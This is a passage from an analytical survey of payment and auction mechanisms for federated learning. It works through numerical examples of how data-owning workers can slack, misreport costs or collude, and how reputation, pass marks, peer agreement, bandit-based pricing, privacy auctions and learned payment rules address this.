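pay = min( reputation × first loser's ratio , budget × own performance ÷ winners' total performance )

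The first amount is a cap, fixed by the bids before training starts. The second depends on what the publisher measures.

In the $15 task the winners are A, B and C, with reputations of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.5, and D's ratio of 5 sets the caps at $5, $4 and $2.50. If everybody performs in line with its reputation, A's share of the budget is 15 × 1.0 ÷ 2.3 = $6.52, so the cap applies and A gets $5. Now suppose that A alone performs at 0.5. The winners' total performance falls to 1.8, A's share is 15 × 0.5 ÷ 1.8 = $4.17, and A gets that. Half the performance has cost A only 17% of its pay. (This is the published rule applied to the example. It is not one of the authors' experiments.)

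The penalty is small for two reasons. First, the caps use only $11.50 of the $15, so A's share can fall a good deal before it drops below the cap. A can lower its performance to 0.65, B to about 0.55 and C to 0.36 without losing any pay. Second, A's performance is part of the total it is divided by, so that total also falls when A performs worse. If all three halved their performance together, their shares wouldn't change, which matters once workers can coordinate.

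If A's cost falls in proportion to its performance, A earns more by underperforming. At a performance of 0.65, A still collects $5 but spends $1.30 instead of $2, so its profit rises from $3.00 to $3.70.

A's reputation record discourages it from slacking. If the same five bids are run again with A's reputation at 0.65, and the proportional-share rule picks the winners, D also wins and A gets about $3.55 for the same performance that earned it $5 the first time. The $1.45 loss is about twice what A gained by slacking. This loss gives a worker a reason to do the work only if it plans to return.

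The proof that an honest price is a worker's best bid assumes that the worker's performance doesn't depend on its bid. That is reasonable if performance depends only on the data a worker owns and its software always trains on all of it. It fails if the worker can decide how much to train, because it can then choose its bid and its effort together. An honest bid earns D nothing, and under the proportional-share rule a winning bid of $3.80 brings it only $3.87 for $4 of work. But D can bid $3.80 and plan to do half the work. Its performance is then 0.4, its pay is 15 × 0.4 ÷ 2.7 = $2.22, and its cost is $2. D makes 22 cents from the false bid, and the publisher has hired a worker that never intended to do the full job.

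Payment by results also moves risk onto honest workers. The paper's guarantee that honest workers don't lose money depends on accurate measurement. If C does its job but an unlucky test scores it at 0.2 instead of 0.5, C gets 15 × 0.2 ÷ 2.0 = $1.50 for work that cost it $2.

In simulations on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, the selection rate for workers with correct data was 100%, against 49% for random choice. This supports choosing workers by reputation when the bad workers simply have bad data. The final model's loss, a measure of its errors, barely differed from that of the 2021 design, which had no payment after the work. One would expect this if simulated workers train the same way however much they are paid. The experiments therefore provide almost no evidence on whether the new payment rule changes anyone's behaviour.

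In the online auction, the publisher also pays after the last round, but the amount is reputation × price × the number of rounds served, with no term for measured performance. A worker that slacks is still paid in full, and only its reputation record suffers.

### How later designs measure a worker

Later designs mostly differ in what they measure. *QuoTa* (2024) tests each worker's uploaded model on data that the server holds and asks two questions about it. One is how far the worker's own model falls short of the combined model. The other is how much accuracy the combined model would lose without this worker. The server compares both figures with that round's averages and merges them into a single number v, which is positive for a poor performance and negative for a good one. The reputation then changes like this:

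- after a poor round, new score = old reputation − v
- after a good round, new score = old reputation + v²

The server blends the new score with the old one, so a single round counts for less. A poor round subtracts v, while a good round adds only v², which is smaller because v is a fraction. When v = 0.2, a poor round takes off 0.2 and a good round adds 0.04, so a worker needs five good rounds to make up for one bad one.

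The server measures workers against the round's averages, so the winners' v's always add up to zero. Losses count in full but gains are squared, so the winners' total reputation falls in any round in which they differ, even if they all trained well.

*QuoTa* handles claims about computing speed better than FMore does. The server installs a cycle counter on each device, works out the real speed from past rounds, and adds a bonus for workers it has seldom tried, so that it keeps learning about them. The claimed speed matters only at the start. However, the model assumes that workers truthfully report how much data they have. According to the truthfulness proof, a winner who overstates the amount would still win and get the same pay. Even if so, the proof doesn't cover workers who would lose without exaggerating, and they are the ones with a reason to do it.

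The payment rule can also pay a winner less than its bid. Each winner gets the bid of the worker that would replace it, or an equal share of the budget if that is smaller. Two winners who bid $7 and $3 against a $10 budget would get at most $5 each, so the first could lose $2 on an honest bid. The proof that pay always covers the bid doesn't exclude this case.

In tests with 20 workers, 8 of whom had mislabelled data, *QuoTa* reached a higher accuracy than a variant of RRAFL adapted to the same setting. *QuoTa* attributes this to ranking by reputation per dollar, which lets in a bad worker if its bid is low enough. This is a fair criticism of Zhang, Wu and Pan's ranking, and *QuoTa* avoids the problem by excluding workers whose reputation is below a minimum.

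*A Truthful and Reliable Incentive Mechanism for Federated Learning* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2023) bases a worker's reputation on the publisher's own experience and on ratings from other publishers, who can also lie. Recent dealings count for more, as do ratings from publishers with a similar business. A worker whose reputation declines during a task gets no pay for that task, a much harsher penalty than a reduced share.

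Xiong and colleagues also studied three ways workers fake quality. A worker that uploads random numbers is easy to catch because its model is very inaccurate. A free rider that returns the shared model appears to do excellent work, because that model combines everybody's work. Xiong and colleagues remark that most incentive designs ignore this trick. The third kind of worker does train, but on much worse data than it promised. In their experiment, its models were far less accurate than the others during the first three rounds and then almost caught up, because every worker starts each round from the same shared model. A publisher that tests workers' models only at the end of training would therefore miss most of this fraud. Measuring how much each update improves the shared model should work better than measuring the accuracy of the worker's own copy.

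Yang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning Incentive Mechanism under Buyers' Auction Market*, measure each worker's contribution with the Banzhaf index, a concept from voting theory. The index is the average change in the publisher's profit when the worker joins, taken over every possible team of the other workers. There are 512 such teams with 10 workers and about 537 million with 30, so all but small projects would have to estimate the index from a sample. A worker's new reputation is a weighted sum of the old one and the latest contribution score. Yang and colleagues store the reputation on a blockchain so that nobody can alter it afterwards, but this doesn't correct a score that was wrong when it was recorded.

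The paper's payment rule is meant to make workers reveal their efficiency θ, a number between 0 and 1, but it doesn't. Producing output q costs a worker q² ÷ (1 + 2θ), and the publisher asks for an output of (1 + 2θ)² ÷ 6. The publisher pays the cost implied by the worker's claimed efficiency, plus a bonus of (1 − θ) times the rate at which cost falls as efficiency rises. For the most efficient worker, with θ = 1, the bonus is zero. That worker produces 1.5 units at a cost of 0.75, is paid 0.75, and makes no profit. If it claims θ = 0.5, the publisher asks for only 0.67 units and pays 0.33. The work actually costs the worker 0.15, so lying earns it 0.18. In the usual theory, by contrast, the most efficient seller earns the largest premium. The paper's simulations wouldn't reveal the mistake, because none of their four questions concerns false reports.

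Madabushi, Wasif and Cho (2025), in *MURIM*, from December 2025, check two claims in every round. Workers report their computing resources, and the server calculates how long a round ought to take with them:

expected time = work per round ÷ reported resources + a fixed overhead

A worker whose actual time fits scores 1, a borderline case 0.5, and a worker that is clearly out of line 0. The second check is on privacy noise, which each worker is supposed to add within a permitted range. The server can't see how much noise a worker added, so it compares workers' contributions, meaning how strongly each update points in the same direction as the combined one, and treats outliers as suspect. This check also gives a score of 1, 0.5 or 0. The product of the two scores is the worker's reliability for the round, and the evidence builds up over time. Pay is the sum of terms for contribution, speed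 and reliability, and the server drops workers whose reliability falls below a threshold.

Madabushi and colleagues tested this with 100 workers, 10 of them liars. When all workers had similar data, the server caught every liar and dropped no honest worker, whatever the threshold. When the data differed from worker to worker, catching more liars meant dropping more honest workers. On handwritten digits, a threshold of 0.07 missed one liar in ten and dropped nobody honest, while 0.10 caught all the liars but dropped about 4 of the 90 honest workers. On census records, catching every liar meant dropping at least 5 honest workers, and 10 at the strictest setting. The outlier test probably explains this, because honest workers with unusual data, such as a clinic with unusual patients, produce unusual updates, though they are often the workers a publisher most wants to keep.

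The right threshold also varied between datasets, and a publisher would have to choose it without knowing who the liars are. The simulated liars followed a fixed script, but a real one could estimate how much exaggeration the timing check tolerates and stay just within that limit. Madabushi and colleagues list truthfulness among the design's properties, but concede that formal guarantees against misreporting and collusion "remain to be developed".

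| Design | What the server measures | What a bad result does | Support for truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| *QuoTa* | Model accuracy, accuracy lost without the worker, real processor speed | Lowers reputation, and exclusion below a minimum | A proof, which skips losers who overstate their data |
| Xiong and colleagues | Signs of sabotage or false data claims, ratings from other publishers | No pay for the task | Claimed for cost and data quality, assuming no collusion |
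| Yang and colleagues | Average effect on the publisher's profit over all teams | Lowers reputation, which decides selection | A stated condition, which the payment formula breaks |
| Madabushi and colleagues | Time per round against reported resources, outlying updates | Lower pay, then removal | Simulation only |

All such records work poorly for newcomers. *Hire When You Need to* (2023) points out that reputation schemes for these auctions depend on earlier dealings with the workers, so a publisher that hires everyone at the start may spend heavily on unknown workers and get little in return. It also objects that the schemes don't let a worker with a bad record redeem itself by improving, and it proposes recruiting workers gradually as training proceeds. The second objection conflicts with the rule that reputation should fall fast and rise slowly. Slow recovery helps deter workers from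 slacking now and then, but it also shuts out a hospital that had one bad month and has since fixed its data.

### Pass marks, deposits and agreement between workers

Some rules make pay depend on the work, so even a worker that will never return has a reason to deliver. The simplest such rule sets a pass mark. In *A Bayesian Incentive Mechanism for Poison-Resilient Federated Learning* (2025), the server keeps a small, clean test set private and measures each update's loss on it. A worker gets a fixed reward if the loss is below a threshold and nothing otherwise, and the server uses only the updates that pass. The test runs each model once, which takes almost no compute compared with training.

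A pass mark would also repair the flaw that D exploited. Suppose the auction fixes the critical price beforehand and pays it only to workers that perform up to their reputation. After winning with a bid of $3.80, D must now perform at 0.8 to get its $3.87. That costs D $4, so it is better off bidding honestly and losing. The repair depends on the quality of the test. If the test is noisy, an honest worker sometimes gets nothing. Workers also have no reason to do better than the mark. The mark has to get stricter as training goes on, because once the shared model is good enough to pass, a worker can return it unchanged and get paid.

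*Long-Term Client Selection for Federated Learning with Non-IID Data* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds a deposit, because its workers are cars, which tend to drop out of contact. A selected car pays the deposit at the start of the round, and the server pays its reward at the end. The deposit discourages the car from leaving before it hands in its results, but it doesn't ensure that the results are good.

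The server judges quality by what each car reports about its data, such as how many examples it has of each category. It tracks which categories the model has seen least and values cars that can supply them. Each category has a most useful amount of data, and the value per example falls above or below that amount, so claiming more data helps only up to a point. Payments follow the VCG idea. Tan and colleagues prove that honest reports are best under their model, and they argue informally that a car gains nothing from lying because it doesn't know which categories are currently scarce.

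That argument is shaky. VCG pays workers according to the value they add, so if the server calculates that value from a worker's own report, the worker can raise its pay with a well-chosen lie. A car may not know the exact counts, but its owner can guess that pictures of snow at night are rarer than pictures of a motorway at noon. Tan and colleagues criticise other designs because workers can learn the evaluation rule by taking part repeatedly, but the cars in their own design also take part repeatedly. In simulations, their method reached its target accuracy in 20% to 75% of the rounds that other methods needed, but those simulations tested the balancing of categories and assumed honest reports.

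Most of these checks need test data that resembles the real task, and a publisher with plenty of it would have less need of other people's. Witt, Toyoda and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning*, do without test data by comparing workers with one another. For each number in the model, the server notes only whether a worker's update moves it up or down. It then pairs two workers at random and scores them in two steps:

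1. On a number that both have updated, they get one point if they agree.
2. They lose one point if one worker's answer on some unrelated number matches the other's answer on a different unrelated number.

The second step subtracts the credit for agreeing by luck. Suppose that up and down are equally common, and that two honest workers each find the right direction 80% of the time, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which is 0.64 + 0.04 = 68% of the time. Their answers on unrelated numbers match 50% of the time, so the average score is 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18. If one of them guesses or always answers "up", agreement falls to 50% and the average score to zero. A saboteur that reverses every answer scores −0.18 on average.

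The guarantee requires that every worker's update is better than a coin flip, that workers' mistakes are independent, and that fewer than half of the workers are dishonest. The honest majority is essential because workers who all reversed their answers would agree just as often as honest workers do. Witt and colleagues prove that the guarantee tolerates a dishonest minority for yes-or-no questions when both answers are correct equally often and errors are evenly spread.

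They tested the method on fine-tuning language models in four areas (general text, finance, medicine and code), using the top configurations from a public leaderboard. Over ten rounds, the updates met the mathematical condition the method requires. Honest workers got the highest rewards, free riders got close to nothing, and workers that reversed their updates got strongly negative scores. They also tested it with five workers on 672 images from a working circuit-board inspection line, where it gave a lower reward to the worker with poor data. The attackers again followed scripts, but the language-model test is closer to current practice than the digit-recognition tests used in most of this literature.

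The scores don't depend on bids, so a publisher that wants price competition would have to combine them with an auction, for instance by setting each winner's critical price in the auction and then scaling it by the agreement score. A worker's score is proportional to its edge over a coin flip, so one that is right 65% of the time instead of 80% gets half the score. Unlike in Zhang, Wu and Pan's rule, its own slacking doesn't shrink the divisor. D would then get $1.94, half of $3.87, for half the performance. If cost falls in proportion to performance, D spends $2 and loses money. But training usually has diminishing returns, so the first half of the improvement tends to cost much less than the second. If D could reach half its performance for $1.20, bidding low and then slacking would earn it 74 cents, while bidding honestly would still earn nothing.

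## Repeated rounds, privacy costs and learned payment rules

Myerson's theorem covers a single round in which bidders can safely tell the auctioneer their costs and the payment rule meets his two conditions exactly. But federated learning can run for hundreds of rounds, a bid can reveal information about the bidder's data, and some recent auctions use a neural network as the payment rule.

### Bids that change later rounds

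Suppose the publisher runs the five-worker auction twice and hires three workers each time. It ranks the bidders by bid divided by reputation and pays critical prices. Everyone starts with a reputation of 1, so honest bids make A, B and C the winners, and D, whose cost is $50, earns nothing. But D has unusually good data and knows the publisher would raise its reputation to 1.6 after seeing its work. The other reputations stay at 1.

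| | D bids $50 in both rounds | D bids $39, then $50 |
|---|---|---|
| Round one | loses, earns $0 | wins, gets $40, loses $10 |
| Round two | loses, earns $0 | wins, gets $64, earns $14 |
| Total | $0 | $4 |

In round two, D's ratio is 50 ÷ 1.6 = 31.25, which ranks it ahead of C. D's critical price is C's ratio times D's reputation, or 40 × 1.6 = $64. Each round is truthful when taken alone, because D's reputation is fixed when it bids. But over both rounds, D does better by bidding below its cost in round one.

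This lie may benefit the publisher, which pays $120 instead of $150 in round one. In round two it pays $144 for a total reputation of 3.6, whereas A, B and C would have cost $150 for a total of 3.0. However, the social cost of round one rises by $10, because D does work that C could have done more cheaply. The practice becomes harmful if a worker builds a good record in one round to slack in later ones.

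The opposite lie hurts the publisher more. Suppose the publisher runs the auction once, then offers each winner its bid plus $5 for a second task. If A bids its true cost of $20, it gets $50 for the first task and $25 for the second, a total profit of $35. If A bids $45, it still wins and gets $50 for each task, a total profit of $60. The lie doesn't lower A's first payment, because a critical price doesn't depend on the winner's own bid. A's only risk is losing its place if rivals bid less than it expects. Economists call a worker's reluctance to reveal a low cost the ratchet effect.

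The publisher can promise not to use old bids in new offers, but this works only if the workers believe it. It can also take a single bid for the whole job, which prevents both lies if the publisher already knows how good each worker is.

### Why it is costly to learn quality and pay truthfully

The publisher usually has to try workers out. Each round it gives to a worker it is unsure about could have gone to the best one so far, but without trials it may never find a better one. Statisticians call this the multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler who has to play slot machines to find out which one pays best.

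Babaioff, Sharma and Slivkins (2008), in *Characterizing Truthful Multi-Armed Bandit Mechanisms*, studied the problem for online advertising. Each advertiser states once, before the first round, how much a click is worth to it. In each round, a website shows one ad and records whether the user clicks. It charges the advertisers after the last round. Nobody knows in advance how often users will click each ad. In distributed learning, the ad corresponds to a worker and the click to an update that improves the model.

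If everybody bids honestly, the value a good learning method loses over T rounds, compared with always showing the best ad, grows as √T. Babaioff and colleagues proved that the loss of a truthful rule without random choices grows at least as fast as T^(2/3). Ignoring constant factors, the truthful rule loses at least 100 over 1,000 rounds, compared with 32 for the ordinary method, and at least 10,000 over a million rounds, compared with 1,000. The gap is even wider when one ad is clearly the best, because the loss of ordinary methods then grows only as the logarithm of T, while the truthful rule's loss still grows as a power of T.

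Myerson's payment can require information the publisher doesn't have, because it depends on how much work a bidder would have received if it had bid differently. Suppose the publisher hires A in round one, likes the result, and keeps A until the end. If A had asked for more, the publisher would have tried B first, and B's result would have determined who worked afterwards. A's payment therefore depends on how well B would have done in round one, which nobody observed because B didn't work.

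A truthful rule that makes no random choices must ignore the bids when it assigns any round whose result can influence later choices. The simplest such rule starts with a trial period of fixed length in which the advertisers take turns, then gives all remaining rounds to the advertiser with the best combination of bid and trial results. Its loss nearly matches the T^(2/3) limit, but it does not use anything the auctioneer learns after the trial.

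The proof is complete for two bidders, but with more it needs the extra condition that changing one bidder's bid never moves a round from one rival to another. The proof also assumes a strict form of truthfulness, under which no bidder regrets an honest bid whatever the clicks turn out to be. The same limit applies when the auction takes a new bid in every round.

Random payments do help. Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins (2010), in *Truthful Mechanisms with Implicit Payment Computation*, found a way to pay truthfully after running the selection only once. For A, whose cost and bid are $20, it works roughly like this if no cost can exceed $100:

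1. With a probability of 1%, the auctioneer replaces A's bid with a random higher one, up to $100. It does the same, independently, for every other worker.
2. It selects the winners using the resulting bids.
3. If A wins, it gets its original bid of $20.
4. If A wins with a raised bid, it also gets a bonus of $80 ÷ 0.01 = $8,000.

The raised bid still wins if it is below $50, which happens 30 times in 80. A therefore has a 0.375% chance of the bonus, and that chance is worth $30 on average. Adding the $20 gives about $50, which is A's critical price. The auctioneer occasionally tries a different bid, so it doesn't have to work out what would have happened with one. With this method, a truthful auction can learn while it runs, and the loss falls back to about √T.

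The drawback is that payments vary enormously. In 99% of auctions, A gets $20 for work that costs it $20. Honest bidding is A's best choice only on average, so a risk-averse worker may prefer to bid differently. The rare payment of $8,020 is also about 45 times the publisher's $180 budget. Raising the probability of changing each bid from 1% to 10% would cut the bonus to $800, but the auctioneer would leave all five bids unchanged in only 59% of auctions, instead of 95%. Babaioff and colleagues report a later proof, by Wilkens and Sivan, that no method can improve on this tradeoff in the worst case.

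The √T result for advertising auctions assumes that click rates stay constant, but training updates usually help less as a model improves. Clicks also come from people other than the advertiser, whereas a worker can decide how hard to train. The theory therefore fits best when the publisher's own software does a fixed amount of training on each worker's machine.

### Long-term auctions with one-round proofs

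The auction among cars by Tan and colleagues is called long-term because it is meant to balance the model's data over all of training. The server also multiplies a car's quality score by a fixed factor below 1 for every round the car has already served, to give other cars a turn.

The proof that honest reports are best compares a car's profits from an honest and a false report within a single round. It ignores the effect on later rounds, which can reverse the result. Suppose each round has one place, a car's data is worth $10 and costs it $4 to use, and each win cuts the car's score by a fifth. The best rival would add $5 of net value in round one. That rival has driven away by round two, and the next best would add only $1.

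Under the VCG rule, a winner's profit is the net value it adds beyond the best alternative. If the car reports its true cost, it earns $6 − $5 = $1 in round one. Its data then counts for only $8, so it earns $4 − $1 = $3 in round two, for a total of $4. If it overstates its cost in round one and loses, its data still counts for $10, and it earns $6 − $1 = $5 in round two.

Sun and colleagues treat every round as a separate auction and say that most work on federated learning auctions does the same. Their workers sell privacy, and the privacy loss accumulates across rounds. They estimate that 200 rounds, each with an ε between 0.1 and 5, give a total ε between about 2 and 100. A worker that refuses to exceed a total of 10 gives up possible later sales when it sells privacy now. Its real cost in each round therefore depends on the prices it expects in future, but a one-round proof of truthfulness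 takes that cost as given.

Zhou and colleagues avoid the problem within a single job by having workers bid once for a whole schedule of rounds. However, their auction doesn't learn about quality during the job, and a worker may still shade its bid if it expects the publisher to return with another job.

### Bids that reveal something about the data

A patient who raises the price of her medical data after seeing a cancer specialist reveals something about her health, even if nobody buys the data. In *Selling Privacy at Auction*, Ghosh and Roth (2010) asked whether an auction can also compensate people for the privacy they lose by naming a price.

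In their model, a hospital already holds one private fact about each of n people, such as whether they have a certain condition, and an analyst wants to know how many do. People can lie about their price for privacy but not about the fact itself. The answer has to be differentially private, meaning that changing one person's data changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. As in Sun and colleagues' auction, a person's cost is v × ε.

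If the auction does not have to keep the bids private, the problem has a truthful solution. The auction buys the same amount of privacy, ε = 1/(n − k), from the k people with the lowest costs. It chooses the largest k for which the k-th person's cost at that ε is at most 1/k of the budget. Each winner receives the smaller of 1/k of the budget and the next person's cost at the same ε.

Suppose the five workers, A to E, want $2, $3, $4, $5 and $7 per unit of ε, and the budget is $9. The auction buys ε = ½ from each of A, B and C. It pays each of them the smaller of a third of the budget, which is $3, and what D would have cost, which is $5 × ½ = $2.50. Each winner therefore gets $2.50.

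If the bids are private too, Ghosh and Roth prove that no such auction can work under the following conditions:

- There is no upper limit on how much people may value their privacy.
- Every honest participant gets enough to cover its whole privacy loss, including what its bid reveals.
- Differential privacy protects the bids as well as the facts, so neither the answer nor the total payment may depend much on any one person's bid.
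- The answer is more useful than guessing n/2 every time.

The proof has four steps:

1. A useful count has to come out differently if everybody has the condition than if few people do. This forces people's ε's to add up to at least ln(4/3), or about 0.29, whatever they bid.
2. The total payment is therefore at least 0.29 times the lowest v. If everyone wants at least $1,000 per unit, the analyst must pay at least $288. If everyone wants at least $1 million, it must pay at least $288,000.
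3. Under differential privacy, a total payment that is impossible for one set of bids must be impossible for every set.
4. Bids can be arbitrarily high, so for any finite payment there is a set of bids that rules it out. No finite payment is therefore possible at all.

Ghosh and Roth find it unsatisfying to cap the bids, even though nobody's privacy is worth an infinite amount, because people who value their privacy above the cap will stay away. If they are also the people with the condition, the count will be too low, and the analyst can't tell by how much. A model trained on data from the cheapest sellers may have the same problem. For example, a clinic for a stigmatised disease might charge the most for its data, or not sell at all.

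*A Survey on Data Pricing* (2020) notes that the impossibility applies if nobody knows beforehand how people's costs relate to their data. It describes the mechanism in Fleischer and Lyu's *Approximately Optimal Auctions for Selling Privacy when Costs are Correlated with Data* (2012) as similar to a posted price. A posted price reveals less than a bid, because a worker discloses only whether its cost is above or below the offer. *Privacy Auctions for Recommender Systems* (2011) avoids the problem by assuming that costs are unrelated to the data, and leaves the harder case to future work.

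Sun and colleagues' main truthful rule for federated learning, PAC, is the same as Ghosh and Roth's rule for unprotected bids. Its formula for ε makes sense for counting people, because leaving out n − k of them already makes the count uncertain by about n − k, so noise of a similar size adds little error. That reasoning doesn't carry over to training a model.

PAC also inherits the assumption that bids reveal nothing sensitive. But Sun and colleagues describe v as higher for medical and financial records, and one of their formulas for v includes how unusual a worker's data is. They rely on a trusted broker to keep bids secret, and they argue that disclosing ε leaks nothing extra because honest reporting is every worker's best choice. This doesn't follow, since an observer learns more from an honest report than from a false one.

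Even a trusted broker can't keep every bid secret, because critical prices reveal some of them. In the example above, a winner that knows the rule and the number of winners can work out from its $2.50 payment that D wants $5 per unit of ε, even though D sold nothing. The same happens in the original five-worker auction, where each winner's $50 payment equals D's bid. The leak may not matter if bids mostly reflect electricity costs, but it could if they reflect how sensitive a patient's data is.

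### Payment rules learned by a neural network

If workers have several private numbers, or if the publisher has an unusual goal, there may be no known formula for truthful payments. One alternative is to train a neural network to choose the winners and payments, and to penalise it whenever a worker could gain by lying.

The size of this gain is called regret. (In the work on learning which ad is best, the same word means lost value.) For one worker and one set of rival bids:

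regret = profit from the best possible false bid − profit from an honest bid

In the five-worker auction with pay-as-bid, A's regret is about $30 and C's is about $10, because C could ask for just under $50. With critical prices, both have zero regret. A rule is truthful exactly when regret is zero for every worker and every possible set of bids.

Sun and colleagues' MFG-RegretNet applies this idea to the sale of privacy. It builds on RegretNet, an earlier neural-network auction by Dütting and colleagues. The network takes in every worker's bid and the average bid, which stands in for the details of the competition. It is trained in a loop:

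1. The program draws sets of made-up bids from an assumed distribution, 64 sets at a time.
2. The network chooses how much privacy to buy from each worker and what to pay.
3. For each worker, the program looks for a profitable lie. It starts from a random bid, changes it in 25 small steps in whichever direction raises the worker's profit, and keeps the best result. The average bid is updated too, so if one of 100 workers raises its bid by $10, the average rises by 10 cents.
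4. The program adjusts the network to do better on its main goal, with penalties for regret and for payments below cost. The regret penalty grows as training goes on.

In this design, each payment is a learned weight between 0 and 1 multiplied by the worker's own bid, so a higher bid brings higher pay if the weight stays the same. To make honest bidding the best choice, the network has to learn to lower the weight in inverse proportion to the bid, at least while the amount of privacy it buys stays the same. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that workers have this reason to inflate their bids and that the rule is "not provably" truthful. Their formal guarantees cover only PAC.

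The paper graphs the measured regret on a normalised scale but gives no numerical values. MFG-RegretNet had the lowest average regret of the learned rules tested, and its regret varied less between workers than RegretNet's. PAC and VCG had almost no regret, as expected of rules that are proven truthful.

Low measured regret is weaker evidence than a proof because the search may miss the best lie, so the measured figure may be too low but not too high. The test used the same search as the training, with 25 steps of size 0.01. If a worker's profit changes by at most $1 for each $1 change in its bid, this search can't move more than 25 cents from its random starting point. The network may have learned to remove profitable lies only where this search looks. A worker with more computing time or a better method could find profitable lies elsewhere.

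The measurement also depends on the bids used. Sun and colleagues draw privacy values from a few standard distributions, and the values of real hospitals or phone owners may not follow any of them. The average can be low even when a few workers have a lot to gain.

Babaioff, Sharma and Slivkins point out that in approximately truthful auctions in general, even small gains from lying can cause problems. A worker may change its bid a great deal for a small profit, and once it suspects that others are lying, its own best bid may change too. They accept that approximate truthfulness is enough if workers lie only for significant gains, which is plausible when finding a good lie takes effort. Measured regret also assumes that the liar knows every rival's bid. A real worker in a sealed-bid auction doesn't, so it would usually gain less than the best lie would bring.

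The experiments give a publisher little reason to prefer the learned rule to PAC. MFG-RegretNet paid out its full budget of 50 per round, while PAC paid out 8.2 from the same budget. Sun and colleagues call the total payment "revenue" and count a higher figure as better, but the publisher pays it. The resulting models were about equally accurate, at 92.4% against 92.6% on handwritten digits and 36.0% against 36.8% on small colour photographs. The workers made a combined profit of 37.2 under the learned rule and 4.1 under PAC.

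The learned rule was also about 100 times faster with 500 workers, but this saved only about 0.15 seconds per auction, which is negligible next to a round of training. Learned payment rules are more promising for auctions where workers have several private numbers and nobody has found an exact rule that works well.

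## Agreements among bidders and bidders with several identities

All the payment rules so far assume that each worker sets its own bid for its own benefit. In a bidding ring, several bidders agree on what each will bid. They may also make side payments, which are payments to one another outside the auction.

In the $15 task, a ring can raise the price by changing one losing bid. A, B and C win with reputations of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.5. D loses, but its bid of $4 sets the price at $5 per unit of reputation. If D agrees to bid $5.30 instead, its ratio of bid to reputation rises from 5 to 6.63, and it still loses. The price rises to $6.52 per unit, the smaller of 6.63 and $15 divided by the winners' total reputation of 2.3.

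| Worker | Payment if D bids $4 | Payment if D bids $5.30 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $5.00 | $6.52 | $1.52 |
| B | $4.00 | $5.22 | $1.22 |
| C | $2.50 | $3.26 | $0.76 |
| D | – | – | – |
| Total | $11.50 | $15.00 | $3.50 |

The publisher hires the same three workers and pays $3.50 more. D loses nothing by helping, and the winners can pay D out of the $3.50. The budget limits the publisher's loss. In the earlier auction, where each winner got the lowest losing bid, D could have raised each payment from $50 to $70, where E's bid would have capped it.

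None of this contradicts Myerson's theorem. Under a truthful rule, a worker's payment can't depend on its own bid, so it depends on the other workers' bids unless the price is posted in advance. The theorem correctly implies that D gains nothing by bidding $5.30 instead of $4, but it doesn't account for A's profit. More generally, as Chen, Micali and Valiant point out in *Robustly Leveraging Collusion in Combinatorial Auctions*, an equilibrium only rules out gains for a player who deviates alone.

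The auction's truthfulness even helps keep the ring stable. In a pay-as-bid auction, a worker that has promised to lose can undercut its partners and take the job at a profit. D can't do that here, because any bid low enough to win would bring it less than its cost. The only promise anyone is tempted to break is the winners' promise to pay D afterwards.

Bidders can also collude in pay-as-bid auctions. *Collusion in Unrepeated, First-Price Auctions with an Uncertain Number of Participants* (Leyton-Brown, Tennenholtz and colleagues) describes a ring that works in a single auction, even though there are no later rounds in which to punish cheats. Bidders join when the organiser invites them and tell it honestly what the object is worth to them. Everyone except the auctioneer gains, including bidders outside the ring. The same is true of the $15 task, where B and C still collect their extra $1.98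 if only A and D make a deal.

### Three standards of protection against groups

Researchers use several definitions of an auction that resists groups, and D's bid of $5.30 passes one of them and fails two.

| Standard | What no group of bidders can do by lying | Does D's bid of $5.30 break it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weak group strategy-proofness | Make every member better off | No, because D gains nothing |
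| Group strategy-proofness | Make some members better off and none worse off | Yes, because A gains and D doesn't lose |
| t-truthfulness | Raise the combined profit of a group of up to t members | Yes, for any t of 2 or more, because A and D together gain $1.52 |

D earns zero whether it helps or not. Under the weak standard, that indifference counts as a reason to refuse, but under the stricter one it doesn't. Neither definition allows for side payments. *Collusion-Resistant Mechanisms for Single-Parameter Agents* (Goldberg and Hartline, 2004) introduced t-truthfulness to cover them.

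The proportional-share rule always meets the weak standard, which is easiest to see if the publisher runs it as a clock auction. The price per unit of reputation falls steadily until the budget covers everybody who is left. E leaves at $8, D leaves at $5 and the clock stops there, giving the same result as sealed bids. In any group that plans to lie, the member whose lie comes first can't gain. If it leaves early, it earns zero. If it stays after the price has dropped below its cost, it can't make a profit, because the price only falls further. Doraszelski, Seim and colleagues (2025), in *Ownership Concentration and Strategic Supply Reduction*, cite a proof by Milgrom and Segal that a broad family of clock auctions has this property.

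VCG payments can fail even the weak standard. Suppose a publisher needs scans from both city and rural patients. One clinic can supply the city scans at a cost of $8, another can supply the rural scans at a cost of $8, and a large hospital can supply both at a cost of $10. If everyone bids honestly, the hospital wins and gets $16. If both clinics bid zero, they win, and each gets the total bid of the cheapest team without it, $10, minus its partner's bid of zero. Each clinic makes $2 without any side payment. The publisher pays $20 instead of $16, and the work costs $16 to do instead of $10. Chen and colleagues cite a more extreme example by Ausubel and Milgrom, in which two colluding buyers who place little value on the goods get all of them from a VCG sale and pay nothing.

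Goldberg and Hartline doubt that group strategy-proofness is of much use in practice. In their example, a service costs $100 to provide, and those who take it split the cost equally. Of 100 people, one values it at $0.99, 98 value it at $1, and the last values it at $100. If everyone is honest, the first person drops out because the price is $1. The others would then owe slightly more than $1 each, so the 98 drop out too, and the last person pays the whole $100. If the first person instead claims a value of $1, all 100 take part at $1 each. The first person loses a cent and the last gains $99. The rule still counts as group strategy-proof because the lie leaves one member of the group worse off, but a two-cent bribe from the last person to the first would leave both better off than if everyone were honest.

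They also show that a small change can make an ordinary second-price auction group strategy-proof on average. With a small probability, they replace the auction with random offers to randomly chosen bidders, so anyone who lies risks missing a good offer. They don't think the changed auction resists collusion much better than the original. If the probability is 1%, claiming $5.30 would cost D at most 1.3 cents, while A would gain $1.52.

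The relevant standard depends on whether bidders can pay one another. Hagen (2023), in *Collusion-proof mechanisms for multi-unit procurement*, calls a group that only coordinates its bids a weak cartel, and one that also exchanges money or work a strong cartel. A rule that deters strong cartels is "reallocation-proof". Bidders in distributed learning could realistically exchange work, since a winner could quietly pass a training job to a cheaper machine.

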